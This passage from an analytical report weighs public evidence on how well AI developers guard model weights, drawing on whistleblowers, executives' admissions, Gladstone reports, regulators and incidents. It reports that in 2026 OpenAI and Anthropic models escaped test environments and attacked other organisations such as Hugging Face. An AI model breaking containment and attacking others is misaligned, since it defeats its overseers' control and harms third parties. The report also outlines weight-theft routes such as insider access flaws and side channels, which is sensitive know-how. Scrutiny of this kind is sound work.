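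Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, resigned within weeks of Aschenbrenner's dismissal and went to Anthropic. In a farewell post that a senator read out at the hearing, Leike listed security among the areas that needed much more of OpenAI's attention and said he was worried that the company was not on course to get them right, but he described no specific flaw. Saunders told the senators that Leike had been his manager for much of his time at OpenAI. The three best-known accounts therefore come from members of one team who worked there at overlapping times and may well have discussed their concerns with each other. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if one of them had worked in a different part of OpenAI, such as its data centres.

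The accounts from 2026 are anonymous. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes how two employees emailed top executives because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures, and months later its models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

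The newspaper saw the messages, so this is better evidence than a recollection years later. But the employees were warning about models escaping from tests, and a model can attack another company while its own weights stay where they are. The executives' reason for pressing on is still relevant to weight theft. Saunders had told the Senate that OpenAI set release dates first and then decided how much safety work would fit.

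Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said that some staff were raising concerns about OpenAI's security practices even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and several former employees told Reuters that they were not surprised. A hidden microphone can be used to steal conversations and plans, so the discovery is better evidence of the company's exposure to spies than of how well it protects weight files.

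Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, had given a different account in 2024, telling The New York Times that the company "started investing in security years before ChatGPT". Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can spend money on security and still have employees who think it is doing too little.

### Why nearly all of them come from OpenAI

No former employee of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI seems to have made a comparable public claim about how easily someone could steal the company's weights. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, also testified at the 2024 hearing, but they criticised how the industry handles safety and did not discuss the theft of weights. Among former Anthropic employees, Ladish came closest, but his estimate was for the whole industry.

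Worse security at OpenAI than at its rivals may explain the pattern, but there are other explanations. When OpenAI's superalignment team broke up in 2024, several people who were worried about powerful AI and used to arguing about it left at about the same time. Some of them were already in the news because of the company's boardroom crisis the previous November. At Google, a separate and much older security organisation protects the infrastructure, so an AI researcher there may know less about its weaknesses. People who leave one AI company also often join another, where they have little to gain by publicly criticising a former employer.

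The silence of former Meta or xAI employees is not evidence that those companies protect their weights better, because the number of complaints depends on how many people are willing to complain as well as on how many problems there are.

OpenAI also gave departing staff a strong reason to keep quiet. Saunders told the senators that departing employees would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company, and that they could not reveal that the agreement existed. Aschenbrenner said he turned down equity worth close to a million dollars rather than sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former safety researcher, also gave up equity to stay free to speak, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2024 that the company had never taken back anyone's equity, that the provision should never have existed, and that he was embarrassed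 not to have known about it.

Former employees still could not say everything after that clause was removed. In an open letter that Saunders attached to his testimony, current and former staff of AI companies asked for the right to raise concerns publicly, but accepted that trade secrets should stay protected. The details of a security flaw could easily count as trade secrets. A responsible witness would also hesitate to describe a flaw that the company had not yet fixed. A vague claim is therefore weak evidence that a witness is being dishonest, although nobody can check it.

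### Who could see what

Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Leike all worked on AI safety research, and none of them ran OpenAI's defences, which limits what their accounts can establish. For example, a researcher might discover that an old password opens the folder where a company keeps its weights, and conclude that theft would be easy. The security team may know that any large transfer out of the building sets off an alarm within minutes, in which case the researcher is too pessimistic. Or the team may know that the alarm has been broken for a month and that somebody used the same password from abroad last week, in which case the danger is greater than the researcher thinks.

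Researchers can reliably say which files they could open, how much the controls got in the way of their work, and what happened when they asked for more protection. Security staff know about the alarms and about both failed and successful attacks, but they have the strictest confidentiality duties and probably the worst career prospects if they break them.

OpenAI had an insider risk team whose job included keeping model weights from reaching outsiders. RAND's SL3 list includes such a programme, so the team's existence counts in OpenAI's favour. Zafar, in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, cited a report by the news site The Information that the company had dismissed some of the team's members, and OpenAI confirmed the changes. The dismissals could mean that the company cut back on this work or reorganised it. The dismissed staff could probably say more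 than Saunders about the risk he described, but none of them has given a public account under their own name.

### Can an old account describe a company now?

Saunders resigned almost three years ago. His testimony describes OpenAI in December 2026 only if the company has left the old flaws open or introduced new ones with the same effect. That is possible, but the particular flaws he knew about are probably gone, because companies tend to fix flaws that hundreds of people could exploit, and OpenAI has replaced its models and much of its computing equipment since GPT-4.

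For the former employee's account to still apply to OpenAI, hundreds of people would also have to still work close enough to the weights for one flaw to expose them, and the company would have to lack a working second layer of defence, such as a limit on how fast data can leave its network. If most researchers now use restricted interfaces, a similar mistake in OpenAI's access controls would do much less damage. Someone who left in early 2024 cannot know about any of this without help from a current employee.

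Saunders's and Aschenbrenner's claims about priorities may have held up better. A company can fix a flaw quickly, but the pressure to release models fast comes from competition, which has not eased since 2024. The emails The New York Times saw suggest this pressure was still overriding employees' security concerns at OpenAI in 2026. However, they come from one dispute, and the company may have accepted many other security proposals that nobody leaked.

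Security reviews from December 2026 offer a rough comparison. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 (SL3) on RAND's scale. If OpenAI has reached SL3, hundreds of engineers should no longer be able to steal its best model. A company just below SL3 could still lack that protection against insiders.

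## What have the companies' own leaders said they cannot protect against?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2023 that a state could steal the company's model weights if it made the theft a top priority. In 2026 Anthropic added that its security was not enough to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using previously unknown flaws. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued in 2024 that spies could easily steal models from most technology companies. None of these admissions covers ordinary criminals, whom Anthropic designed its current defences to stop.

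### A state's top priority

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Patel asked Amodei whether Anthropic could keep a dedicated state from getting the weights of Claude 2. Amodei replied that it depended on how dedicated the state was, and that "they would succeed" if stealing the weights were its top priority.

He also said that Anthropic wanted an attack on it to cost more than training a model from scratch, and that it was "not there yet". He wouldn't say what he thought an attack would cost, for fear of inviting one. Elsewhere in the interview he accepted that models like Claude 2 cost very roughly $100 million to train, so a successful attack would have cost less than that. This leaves open whether an attack was within the $10 million budget of an ordinary state operation (OC4), since the cost could have been $5 million or $50 million.

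Anthropic's goal also gets harder to meet as models become more expensive to train. Once a model costs $1 billion to train, Anthropic has to make stealing it cost more than the entire budget of a top-priority operation (OC5) to meet the goal. Amodei didn't think meeting the goal would guarantee safety either, because a thief without the talent to train a model might still prefer to steal one.

"They would succeed" is the bluntest of the admissions, but it is little evidence about Anthropic specifically. No AI company could meet SL5, so the head of any of them could truthfully have said the same.

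Amodei was more specific about physical attacks. He said some of the most expensive attacks involve entering a data centre to take the data, or intercepting it on its way to the company. Anthropic used cloud providers' data centres, so its security depended partly on theirs. Three years later, Anthropic expected this exposure to grow as it added computing capacity from providers whose security varied, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog rud.is.

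### Ordinary state operations

In the same 2026 report, Anthropic said that its current protections do not cover state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days, meaning several unknown flaws exploited one after another, and that no frontier developer protects against them. States can stockpile zero-days, so an attack of this kind doesn't have to be a top-priority operation. Anthropic's admission is therefore hard to reconcile with SL4, and it is more informative than Amodei's answer in 2023.

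The engineer Nova DasSarma described an inventive attack of this kind in an interview excerpted in *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), a podcast compilation from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. Hackers working for a state sent a file to people's phones through Apple's iMessage, and the attack worked without the owner tapping anything. The file used an old compression format from the days of photocopiers, which lets a file define its own patterns. The hackers arranged these patterns into logic gates and built a working computer inside the phone's decompression software, which then delivered the attack. DasSarma said the defence would have been to strictly limit what phones can reach, or not to have phones, and that either is difficult in a large organisation.

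Zuckerberg's claim, in a July 2024 open letter called *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (Pigman 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist*), was broader and vaguer. He wrote that America's adversaries are great at spying, that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", and that most technology companies are far from working in a way that would make it harder (quoted in Slashdot, *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway*).

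Some thumb drives hold a terabyte, enough for Dean's model of December 2024, and at 400 megabytes a second a thief could fill one in about 42 minutes. But the thief would first have to reach a machine that holds the weights in readable form and can write them to a drive. Encryption and restricted interfaces are meant to prevent this. Zuckerberg did not say which companies lacked such controls, or whether Meta was one of them.

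### Insiders

If everyone at a 1,000-person company knows every secret, Amodei told Patel in 2023, "I guarantee you have a leaker" and also a spy. He was talking about know-how rather than weights. Anthropic had spent the previous few months dividing up its methods for more efficient training so that very few people could leak all of them. Weights are harder to divide up, because anyone who copies the whole file has a working model.

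By August 2026, Anthropic had conceded that sophisticated insiders could defeat its protection for the weights themselves. Whether it could still be at SL3 depends on who counts as sophisticated. It could if Anthropic means only engineers working for a foreign intelligence service, but not if it means any employee with regular access to the systems that handle weights.

OpenAI was more reassuring in an October 2023 blog post, which VentureBeat quoted. The company said it was "continuing to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" and distributed the weights of its unreleased models only to Microsoft, its technology partner. Saunders's later testimony about the same period doesn't contradict this, because OpenAI's statements about its spending and where it sent its weights don't show whether an engineer could have got around the controls.

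### Criminals

In May 2025, Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections, which include security measures against non-state attackers, and wrote that its first implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect". This is the closest any company has come to admitting that it cannot protect against criminals, but the remark covered misuse safeguards as well as weight security and doesn't identify a weakness in either.

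Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that he spent "almost half" of his time thinking about how to protect the file that holds the weights. He found it alarming that criminals, terrorists or states might get it, but he did not say that any of them could. He said the job was hard because good security engineers were scarce, and none specialised in AI because the field was too new. A new computing cluster or new chips arrived every month, so "what was true a month ago has completely changed". He also had to keep the weights safe without slowing down researchers who were eager to publish.

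Clinton expected that within a year or two attackers would find flaws far more easily, so companies would have to patch their software every day instead of waiting for a scheduled "Patch Tuesday". He seems to have been broadly right, judging by how quickly attackers could exploit new flaws by 2026.

His colleague Nick Joseph said in another of the interviews that 80,000 Hours excerpted that "you can never get to zero risk." He was responding to the host, Rob Wiblin, who suggested that Anthropic's own safety policy might one day require more security than anyone could achieve, while less careful rivals carried on. Joseph didn't expect Anthropic to write a policy demanding zero risk. A company could give only one person access to the weights, he said, but this would make it less productive. Anthropic therefore expected to accept some risk of theft even from attackers it was trying to stop.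 Joseph accepted that it might be impossible to train a sufficiently dangerous model safely, and hoped that the case for a pause would be much clearer by then.

### Did the admissions change?

| Date | Speaker | Attacker | What they conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Amodei, on the Dwarkesh Podcast | A state that makes the theft its top priority | "They would succeed" |
| July 2024 | Zuckerberg, quoted by Slashdot | Foreign spies | Theft from most technology companies is "relatively easy" |
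| By March 2025 | Joseph, in 80,000 Hours | None in particular | A company "can never get to zero risk" |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Non-state attackers | The first version of its protections would have flaws |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, summarised by rud.is | Sophisticated insiders, and states with novel chains of zero-days | No frontier developer's security is good enough |

Anthropic's admissions became broader between 2023 and 2026, but this doesn't mean its security got worse. In 2023 Amodei was answering one question in a long interview. Anthropic had around 150 people at the time, and he called its security very high for a company of that size. Nobody asked him whether an employee could take the weights. The 2026 statement is part of a 186-page document that Anthropic wrote to describe its risks, so the statement would cover more kinds of attacker even if nothing had changed.

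Anthropic believes the problem is getting harder, partly because it has a growing number of data centres. In August 2026, it also said that AI models were improving faster than defences, which helps attackers, and that it expected its other safeguards to make theft more attractive. As Anthropic makes it harder to open an account under a false name or to train a copy on a model's answers, stealing the weights becomes a better option for someone who wants a powerful model without restrictions.

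Anthropic's plans suggest that it considers the gap large. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company says it must "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in several areas, and it puts preventing the theft and sabotage of its models first. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's plan to complete "moonshot R&D for security" against the world's best-resourced attackers by the time AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic was still looking for "possibly unconventional" methods, so it presumably had no solution ready.

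### What the speakers wanted

Zuckerberg was arguing that companies should publish their weights. If China will steal closed models anyway, he reasoned, keeping them secret mainly hurts America's allies and smaller organisations, which don't have spies to steal for them. The argument works only if theft is easy, and Meta stood to gain if people accepted it, because it was competing with OpenAI and Google by giving its models away. Zuckerberg's conclusion also doesn't follow from poor security alone. Companies could improve their security instead, and publishing the weights gives them to criminals who could never have stolen them.

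Meta's other statements are somewhat at odds with Zuckerberg's 2024 letter. In 2023 the company committed to securing its unreleased frontier weights and limiting access to people "whose job function requires" it, according to VentureBeat. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Fortune (2025). Holding back a dangerous model makes sense only if secrecy offers some protection, at least against people other than spies. In August 2026 he again asked for lower American barriers to open models, this time to compete better with Chinese rivals, according to Reuters. The letter is therefore weak evidence about how secure any particular company was.

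In *Security controls including securing model weights*, Anthropic instead recommends regulation to encourage stronger security at frontier developers, and calls itself a "consistent advocate" of such security. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei called for companies that develop advanced models to have strong security standards for their weights. He has also argued for limits on exports of AI technology, the main subject of his February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, which also covered defences against espionage. The risk of theft also supports the case for export limits, since a thief needs advanced chips to run a stolen model at scale.

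These motives give Anthropic a reason to describe the whole industry as insecure. But admitting that its own weights are vulnerable could worry customers and encourage attackers, and if it only wanted regulation, it could have criticised its rivals instead. Amodei also told Patel that security is "not something you can trumpet", because so much of the work has to stay secret. A company gets little public credit for good security, so it has little to gain by volunteering that its security is poor.

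Anthropic's claim about other developers deserves less trust than its claim about itself. In 2023 Amodei declined to comment on rivals' security because he didn't know what was happening inside those companies. Three years later Anthropic said that none of them met the standard. That may well be true, and most outside analysts would agree, but the claim also makes Anthropic's shortcomings look unavoidable.

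Two former American officials gave the Financial Times a less forgiving account in December 2026. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "could do a lot more" and that the government should require it, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who had studied both companies' security, listed some measures: cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. These would slow model development, so on this view, part of the gap that Anthropic admits to comes from choosing speed over security. Rosen also thought the companies needed government help, including classified assessments of the threats they face, so Anthropic's request for such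 help isn't unreasonable just because it serves the company's interests.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews that placed it at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the company said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating, but Anthropic had already conceded in August that its security was not good enough against capable states. How well it can stop criminals and ordinary insiders remains in dispute, and its public report doesn't settle that. The report lists ten security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's network and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. Anthropic blacked out caveats about six of them and didn't reveal which six.

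## What have governments' own inquiries and commissioned reports found?

No government appears to have published its own assessment of how well a frontier developer protects its model weights. Official bodies have mostly recommended protections or looked into other problems. The closest substitutes for such an assessment are two reports by Gladstone AI, a small American company that advises federal agencies. The US State Department paid for the first, published in March 2024, in which staff at AI companies said a capable attacker could steal their best models. The second, published in April 2025, names no government sponsor. It includes a former OpenAI researcher's account of two flaws that together exposed the company's weights to its own employees.

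### The State Department's study

The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation deals with dangers such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In October 2022 it invited bids for a study to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone, a four-person company that had already briefed the bureau on AI, won the $250,000 contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*.

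The result was *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), by the brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. Over thirteen months they spoke with more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, cloud providers, security experts and staff of AI companies. The report mainly covers the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of human control over it. It discusses theft because theft could put a dangerous model in hostile hands. The executive summary cites only an earlier survey by the same three authors for that warning.

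TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* quotes a passage from the full 247-page report. Security at many frontier developers could not withstand a sustained campaign by a sophisticated attacker, according to "the private judgment of many of their own technical staff". The report adds that attempts to steal models would probably succeed without direct government help, "if they have not already".

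This view is hard to weigh because the quoted passages don't give the number of staff who held it or where they worked. They could be most of one company's security team or a small fraction of the industry's researchers. Jeremie Harris told TIME that the project had become a clearing house for researchers worried about where their companies were heading, so the people who talked were probably more worried than their colleagues.

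In June 2024 the brothers gave The Washington Times (2024) some examples, again without naming companies. They said that staff worked on their laptops at the nearest Starbucks, and that some people ran experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. These models were probably small, since a frontier model would not fit in an ordinary laptop's memory, but an attacker who steals a laptop that is logged in to company systems can still use it to access those systems.

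The brothers also described a security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model had yet matched the company's own. They rightly considered this poor reasoning, since a government that had stolen a model would not need to reveal it. But the newspaper heard the story third-hand at best, from Edouard Harris, who had heard it from an insider.

Google DeepMind told The Washington Times that it takes security seriously, without addressing the examples. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond.

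The State Department chose the question and paid for the study, but it has never endorsed Gladstone's conclusions about the companies' security. The first page of *Defense in Depth* carries a notice that its contents do not reflect the government's views, and the department told the newspaper that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might draw on. The department did not answer when TIME asked whether it had decided to monitor AI.

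The report recommended that Congress ban training above a set amount of computing power, and that the authorities urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. Poor security strengthened the case for both measures. Beall left Gladstone to start a political fundraising group for AI safety, which launched on the day the report came out. The report's other main argument had a similar weakness. *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) points out that the report's authors acknowledged having "no direct empirical evidence" that a future human-level AI would behave dangerously.

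### Two flaws at OpenAI

In their second report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) asked what it would take to protect a possible American government AI project from China. The project would aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every task. The brothers interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, including intelligence professionals, former special forces soldiers, and researchers and executives at AI companies.

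The report's front page lists only its two authors, with no sponsor or official disclaimer. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the brothers said an unredacted version had circulated in the Trump White House shortly before publication. The White House did not respond to Perrigo's questions. The report is best treated as private research that officials may have read.

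Its most specific evidence about weights comes from one former OpenAI researcher, whom the authors do not name. He said he had known of several critical vulnerabilities, and the report describes two:

- The first let users do things that the authors blacked out, "such as granting access to the weights" of OpenAI's most valuable model.
- The second would have let any employee copy weights from the company's servers without detection. OpenAI's red team had found it, and staff had recorded it in internal documents and on Slack, the company's messaging system.

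An employee could have used the first flaw to reach the weights and the second to get them out. By this account, both layers of defence that SL3 calls for had failed. The researcher said that the problems went unaddressed for months after staff reported them to the security teams and management. (Perrigo's article mentions this delay only for the flaw reported on Slack.) The researcher did not know whether OpenAI had ever fixed the problems.

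This account goes further than William Saunders's Senate testimony, which left open whether OpenAI would have noticed a theft. But the two accounts may not be independent, because the unnamed researcher could be someone who had already spoken in public, or could have heard about the flaws from the same colleagues.

The report also gives no dates for the two flaws. They could be used together only if both were open at the same time, which the report implies but doesn't show. Flaws from 2022 would also be much weaker evidence about OpenAI's security in 2025 than flaws from late 2024.

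OpenAI told Perrigo that it was not entirely clear what the claims referred to, but that they "appear outdated" and did not reflect its current practices. It added that a committee of its board oversees a rigorous security programme. The flaws could still have been real, because OpenAI said only that the claims were old. But the company would have struggled to rebut claims whose technical details the authors had removed. If OpenAI recognised the flaws, it could have settled at least part of the matter by saying when it fixed them.

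Harris and Harris argued that if they had heard about the flaws, China probably had too. This doesn't follow, because the researcher chose to confide in them, and China would have needed its own source.

They also reported that most American frontier developers had improved their security "somewhat" since the first report, and several researchers told them the same. This finding is more credible than many of their others because it weakens their case for government intervention. But they didn't measure the improvement, and they still thought security was "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks".

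The brothers did not place any company on RAND's scale. One of their interviewees, a security expert who often works with frontier developers, said that the next generation of models could already need SL4, and that reaching it would take at least one and a half to two years and a massive investment. By that estimate, a company that started when the report came out would have reached SL4 between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. The reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in December 2026, which suggests that neither had reached SL4 by then.

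The report therefore agrees with nearly every other outside judgement about attacks by states. The two flaws are more useful as evidence about insiders. If the account is accurate, OpenAI was below SL3 while both flaws were unfixed. That fits Dean's rating of level 2 for December 2024, if the flaws still existed then.

Intelligence officials also raised a problem with the scale itself. They said that states often train or back criminal groups, which can then use methods that most analysts would expect only from a government. A developer secure against ordinary criminals might still lose its weights to such a group, so the officials thought that stopping non-state attackers would require many measures from SL4 and SL5.

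### Inside a data centre

In November 2024 the report's team visited a data centre that held AI computing clusters, accompanied by former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. Few outside assessors of AI developers' security have described getting this close to the machines. Some of the report's most alarming findings came from the visit, and others came from the team's interviews.

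| Weak point | What an attacker might do | Evidence in the public version |
|---|---|---|
| A component whose name the authors removed | Shut down a $2 billion site for six months or more, for $20,000 to $30,000 | Estimates by a special forces operator and the site's head of security |
| Small management chips on server boards, which run even when the server is off | Spy on servers or sabotage them | One Taiwanese company makes 70% of them; no example of a compromised chip |
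| Electromagnetic signals, sound and vibration from equipment | Recover encryption keys and possibly whole sets of weights | A live demonstration on a small model |
| Software libraries that developers use | Get into the systems that train and run models | A specialist's statement that several libraries had been compromised in the past |

The cheap attack in the first row is sabotage, which stops a developer from using its computers but doesn't give anyone a copy of the weights. Harris and Harris argued that sabotage can lead to theft, because a developer in a hurry might move its work to a less secure site after losing its best one. This is plausible in a close race between countries, but bribing an engineer, where possible, would be a more direct way to steal the weights.

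The third row bears directly on weights. Computers leak faint signals as they work, and an attacker with the right equipment can sometimes use these to reconstruct what the computer is processing. The usual view is that such leaks are too slow to carry a whole model. At a thousand bits a second, for instance, a one-terabyte file would take about 250 years to leak. A 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second, so a thief might steal the key this way and get the encrypted file by other means.

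According to the report, some states could plausibly extract weights directly under certain conditions, but the reasons are redacted. In the demonstration its authors saw, hackers worked out the architecture of a small AI model from the power its hardware used. An architecture describes only a network's layout and contains far less information than the weights.

The visit covered one site, and the authors wrote that security practices vary widely between data centres. They did not say whether any frontier developer kept its weights at that site. Perrigo reports that they also learned of an attack on a leading technology company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property. They did not name the company, and the stolen material could have been weights, code or chip designs.

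### Has China already stolen the weights?

Harris and Harris begin by declaring all American frontier developers "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or hackers inside them. They later attribute this assessment to a former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence. He may well be right, as the estimates from Dean's second poll also suggest. But penetration would also include an informant in the sales department who couldn't copy the weights.

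The report's evidence about staff has the same gap. A senior researcher at one developer said that well over half of its researchers were born abroad and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. Former intelligence officials described how the Chinese state puts pressure on people through relatives in China, starting with lost healthcare or job prospects and sometimes ending in imprisonment. This shows that China could try to coerce many people, but not how many have given in or whether any could reach the weights.

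The brothers' statements about theft became firmer. In the 2024 passage that TIME quoted, they wrote that thefts of models were likely to succeed and might already have happened. Three months later Edouard Harris told The Washington Times that American AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis". In 2025 the brothers wrote that insiders they had interviewed before March 2024 had told them states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. They named no stolen model, company or date. The redacted text may contain better evidence, but as published, this is their most serious claim about weights and their least supported.

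By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" as of December 2025. This doesn't refute the brothers, since a company can hide a theft or fail to notice it. But insiders could know about regular thefts only if somebody had noticed them, and almost two years after those interviews, no details of any theft had become public.

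### What the access was worth

Gladstone's reports draw on unusual access, but readers can check very little in them. Some of the secrecy is justified, because sources could have lost their jobs and nobody should publish working instructions for disabling a data centre. The brothers offered to brief officials privately on some of the details they left out, so officials could have tested claims that the public has to take on trust.

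The reports would be more useful if they had included details that carry little risk, such as how many interviewees had worked on security at a frontier developer, how recently, and at how many companies. They could also have included whether anyone other than the former researcher had confirmed the two OpenAI flaws. Without these details, the 200 conversations in 2024 and the 100 interviews in 2025 may make the claims about weights seem more widely supported than they were. Many interviewees for the second report were experts on other subjects, such as energy, constitutional law and export controls.

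Perrigo describes the second report as hawkish, though it takes no position on whether the government should start a superintelligence project. It recommends a much larger role for the security services, including having the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, test developers' defences. That would suit Gladstone, whose business is advising the government on AI security. This commercial interest is a reason to discount the broad, dramatic claims more heavily than the specific ones, though it doesn't make the researcher's account false.

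### Official judgements since

Governments set up the *International AI Safety Report* after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but independent experts had full control of the content, so its conclusions are not those of any government. The experts found that some developers had promised to protect their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others had promised nothing in public. They also wrote that closing the security gaps would take substantial spending on hardware, software, staff and buildings.

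This is a judgement that security falls short, but it draws on published research and companies' promises. It doesn't assign the developers security levels or identify which attackers each could stop.

The experts noted that good judgements are scarce partly because AI developers lack governments' access to classified intelligence about threats. Governments' lack of knowledge about the developers is just as serious a problem. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that "the government doesn't really know what's going on in the labs", and that companies were cracking down on technical staff they suspected of talking to it. To judge whether a particular attack would succeed, officials need both what intelligence agencies know about attackers' capabilities and what companies know about their own defences.

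In the United States, Congress has mostly considered what to do next. In 2024 its commission on economic and security relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI. In 2025 members of both parties proposed the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a "playbook" for protecting highly sensitive AI systems. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) reports that the playbook would cover vulnerabilities, threat detection, cyber and physical security, and emergency plans. The playbook could help developers defend themselves, but writing it wouldn't require the NSA to inspect any company or publish its findings.

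RAND also focused on future arrangements in its 2025 study of how to govern AI security. It compared seven American systems for making companies meet security rules in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It warned that very strict requirements could hold back innovation and shut out small companies.

In 2025 a House committee on China concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek was "highly likely" to have built its R1 model by unlawful distillation, a finding that Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited in testimony to the committee in April 2026. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, in this case OpenAI's. It requires access only to the answers, so the finding is not evidence of how well OpenAI guarded its weights.

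DeepSeek's use of distillation is at most mild evidence that China did not have OpenAI's weights. A company with a stolen copy might have no need to distil, but Chinese intelligence could have taken the weights and kept them from DeepSeek. Distillation is also cheap and easier to deny than a break-in, so a rival may use it even if it has stolen weights.

On 4 June 2026 a House subcommittee on cybersecurity held a hearing called "The AI Security Landscape". Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, submitted written testimony for the Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He wrote mainly about how attackers and defenders could use AI and the danger that rivals would distil American models. He listed access controls, penetration testing, red-teaming and continuous monitoring among the basic protections for advanced AI systems, but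 did not assess how well the six members applied them.

Meserole also asked for clear guidance on which security information companies can share under antitrust and export-control law. Legal uncertainty may be one reason developers don't compare their weaknesses more openly, although they also have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

The British government's AI Security Institute tests what models can do. Meserole cited its finding that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a complex simulated cyberattack. Such tests help show what attackers may soon be able to do, but the institute does not appear to have published an assessment of whether any developer could protect its weights from them.

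### What regulators asked in 2026

Regulators began questioning Anthropic and OpenAI more closely in 2026, after both companies' models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. A monitoring tool at OpenAI had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

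The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026), and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The reported topics don't explicitly include weight security, although "safeguards" could cover it. The FTC is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it could also look into whether a company had misled customers about how well it protected its models. It has not published any findings about either company's defences.

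The European Commission reportedly asked narrower questions. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

Containing a model under test and protecting its weights are different tasks, but both involve restricting outbound network connections. If a test machine could reach the internet when it should not have, someone who got a weight file onto that machine might also be able to send it out. The companies' answers could therefore provide some information about one of the controls that protect weights. They would show much less about who can open the files or whether anyone would notice a bribed employee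 copying them.

The Commission can also ask broader questions under the EU's AI Act. The act requires frontier developers to adopt safety policies like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026). That framework covers security controls as well as safeguards on what models do. European officials could ask a company to show that it has the protections it promised in its policy. If they published the answers, the result could be the first official account of a frontier developer's weight security to draw on the company's own records.

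## What do disclosed security incidents show?

No theft of a frontier developer's closed weights appears to have become public by early December 2026. The disclosed incidents involved internal messages, chip designs, source code and, in one case, unauthorised use of a model that Anthropic had kept from general release. The people responsible included a hacker who apparently acted alone, an engineer secretly running another company, a private chat group, and three security researchers taking part in OpenAI's testing programme. None is known to have had a state's resources.

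The attacker classes in the last column are rough inferences from each attacker's access, time and money.

| Incident | When it happened | What people reached | How it came out | Time until public | Attacker class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into OpenAI's messaging | Early 2023 | Staff discussions of its technology | Two unnamed people told a newspaper | More than 14 months | OC1 or OC2, if OpenAI judged the hacker correctly |
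| Linwei Ding's theft from Google | May 2022 to May 2023 | More than 1,000 files on chips and data-centre software | Criminal charges | About 21 months from the first upload | OC3, as an insider |
| Anthropic's content system | March 2026 | Details of an unannounced model | A news report | Unknown | No attacker needed |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | March 2026 | The application's source code | Anthropic exposed it publicly by mistake | Unknown | No attacker needed |
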